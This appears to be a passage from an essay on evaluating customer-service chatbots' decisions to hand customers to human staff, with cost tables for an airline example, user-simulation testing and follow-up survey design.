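The expected responses are still somebody's opinion, so several people who have closed a relative's account could judge each version without seeing one another's answers. If they split evenly over whether the user needs a human, the test should accept an offer to transfer her but not require a transfer.

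The test should report missed and needless handoffs separately, then weight them by their cost and by how often each situation occurs in real chats. The next table does this for the airline's 10,000 chats and shows the added cost compared with perfect decisions. It assumes that employees remove 60 percent of the cost of an unmet need. A needless handoff costs 1. After subtracting the employee time saved, a missed handoff costs 3.8 if c<sub>n</sub> is 8 and 8.6 if c<sub>n</sub> is 16.

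| Assistant | Missed | Needless | Extra cost, c<sub>n</sub> = 8 | Extra cost, c<sub>n</sub> = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hands off | 500 | 0 | 1,900 | 4,300 |
| Catches 90%, with 10% false alarms | 50 | 950 | 1,140 | 1,380 |
| Catches 60%, with 1% false alarms | 200 | 95 | 855 | 1,815 |

The more cautious detector is better if a missed handoff is considered less than 5.7 times as bad as a needless one, and worse if it is considered more than that. A company should therefore publish the counts of both errors, so that people who weigh them differently can redo the comparison.

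Before trying the assistant on real customers, developers could test it with people playing customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did this with τ-bench, replacing the simulated customers with humans while keeping the agent and the scoring the same, and then surveyed the participants about the agent's performance. Role-players can show whether an offer is confusing or a transfer feels abrupt, but not what a widow experiences when she closes her husband's account.

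For that, the company has to ask its own customers. A few days after the chat, when customers know how things turned out, it should contact some who were handed off and some who were not, including people who stopped replying. Customers who reached an employee can say whether that person solved anything, which would help estimate r. Optional ratings at the end of a chat are a poor substitute because few customers give them.

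Missed handoffs will be hard to find. In the airline example, the detector that catches 90 percent keeps 8,600 passengers with the bot, of whom only 50 needed a person. A survey of 1,000 of the 8,600 would find about six, even if everyone replied. That is too few to tell whether the detector's recall is nearer 80 or 96 percent. The airline could instead survey a larger share of the passengers most likely to have needed a person, such as those who had written before, and adjust the totals for the extra sampling. It would still need to survey some of the rest, because some of them have needs that its software cannot recognize.

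The survey question should mention the wait, because many people will otherwise say they would have liked to talk to a human. "Would you have waited 20 minutes to speak to someone who could reopen the search?" is closer to the choice the assistant could have offered. The airline should also ask at the end of the chat for permission to follow up, since a bereaved passenger may not want a questionnaire about the lost letters.
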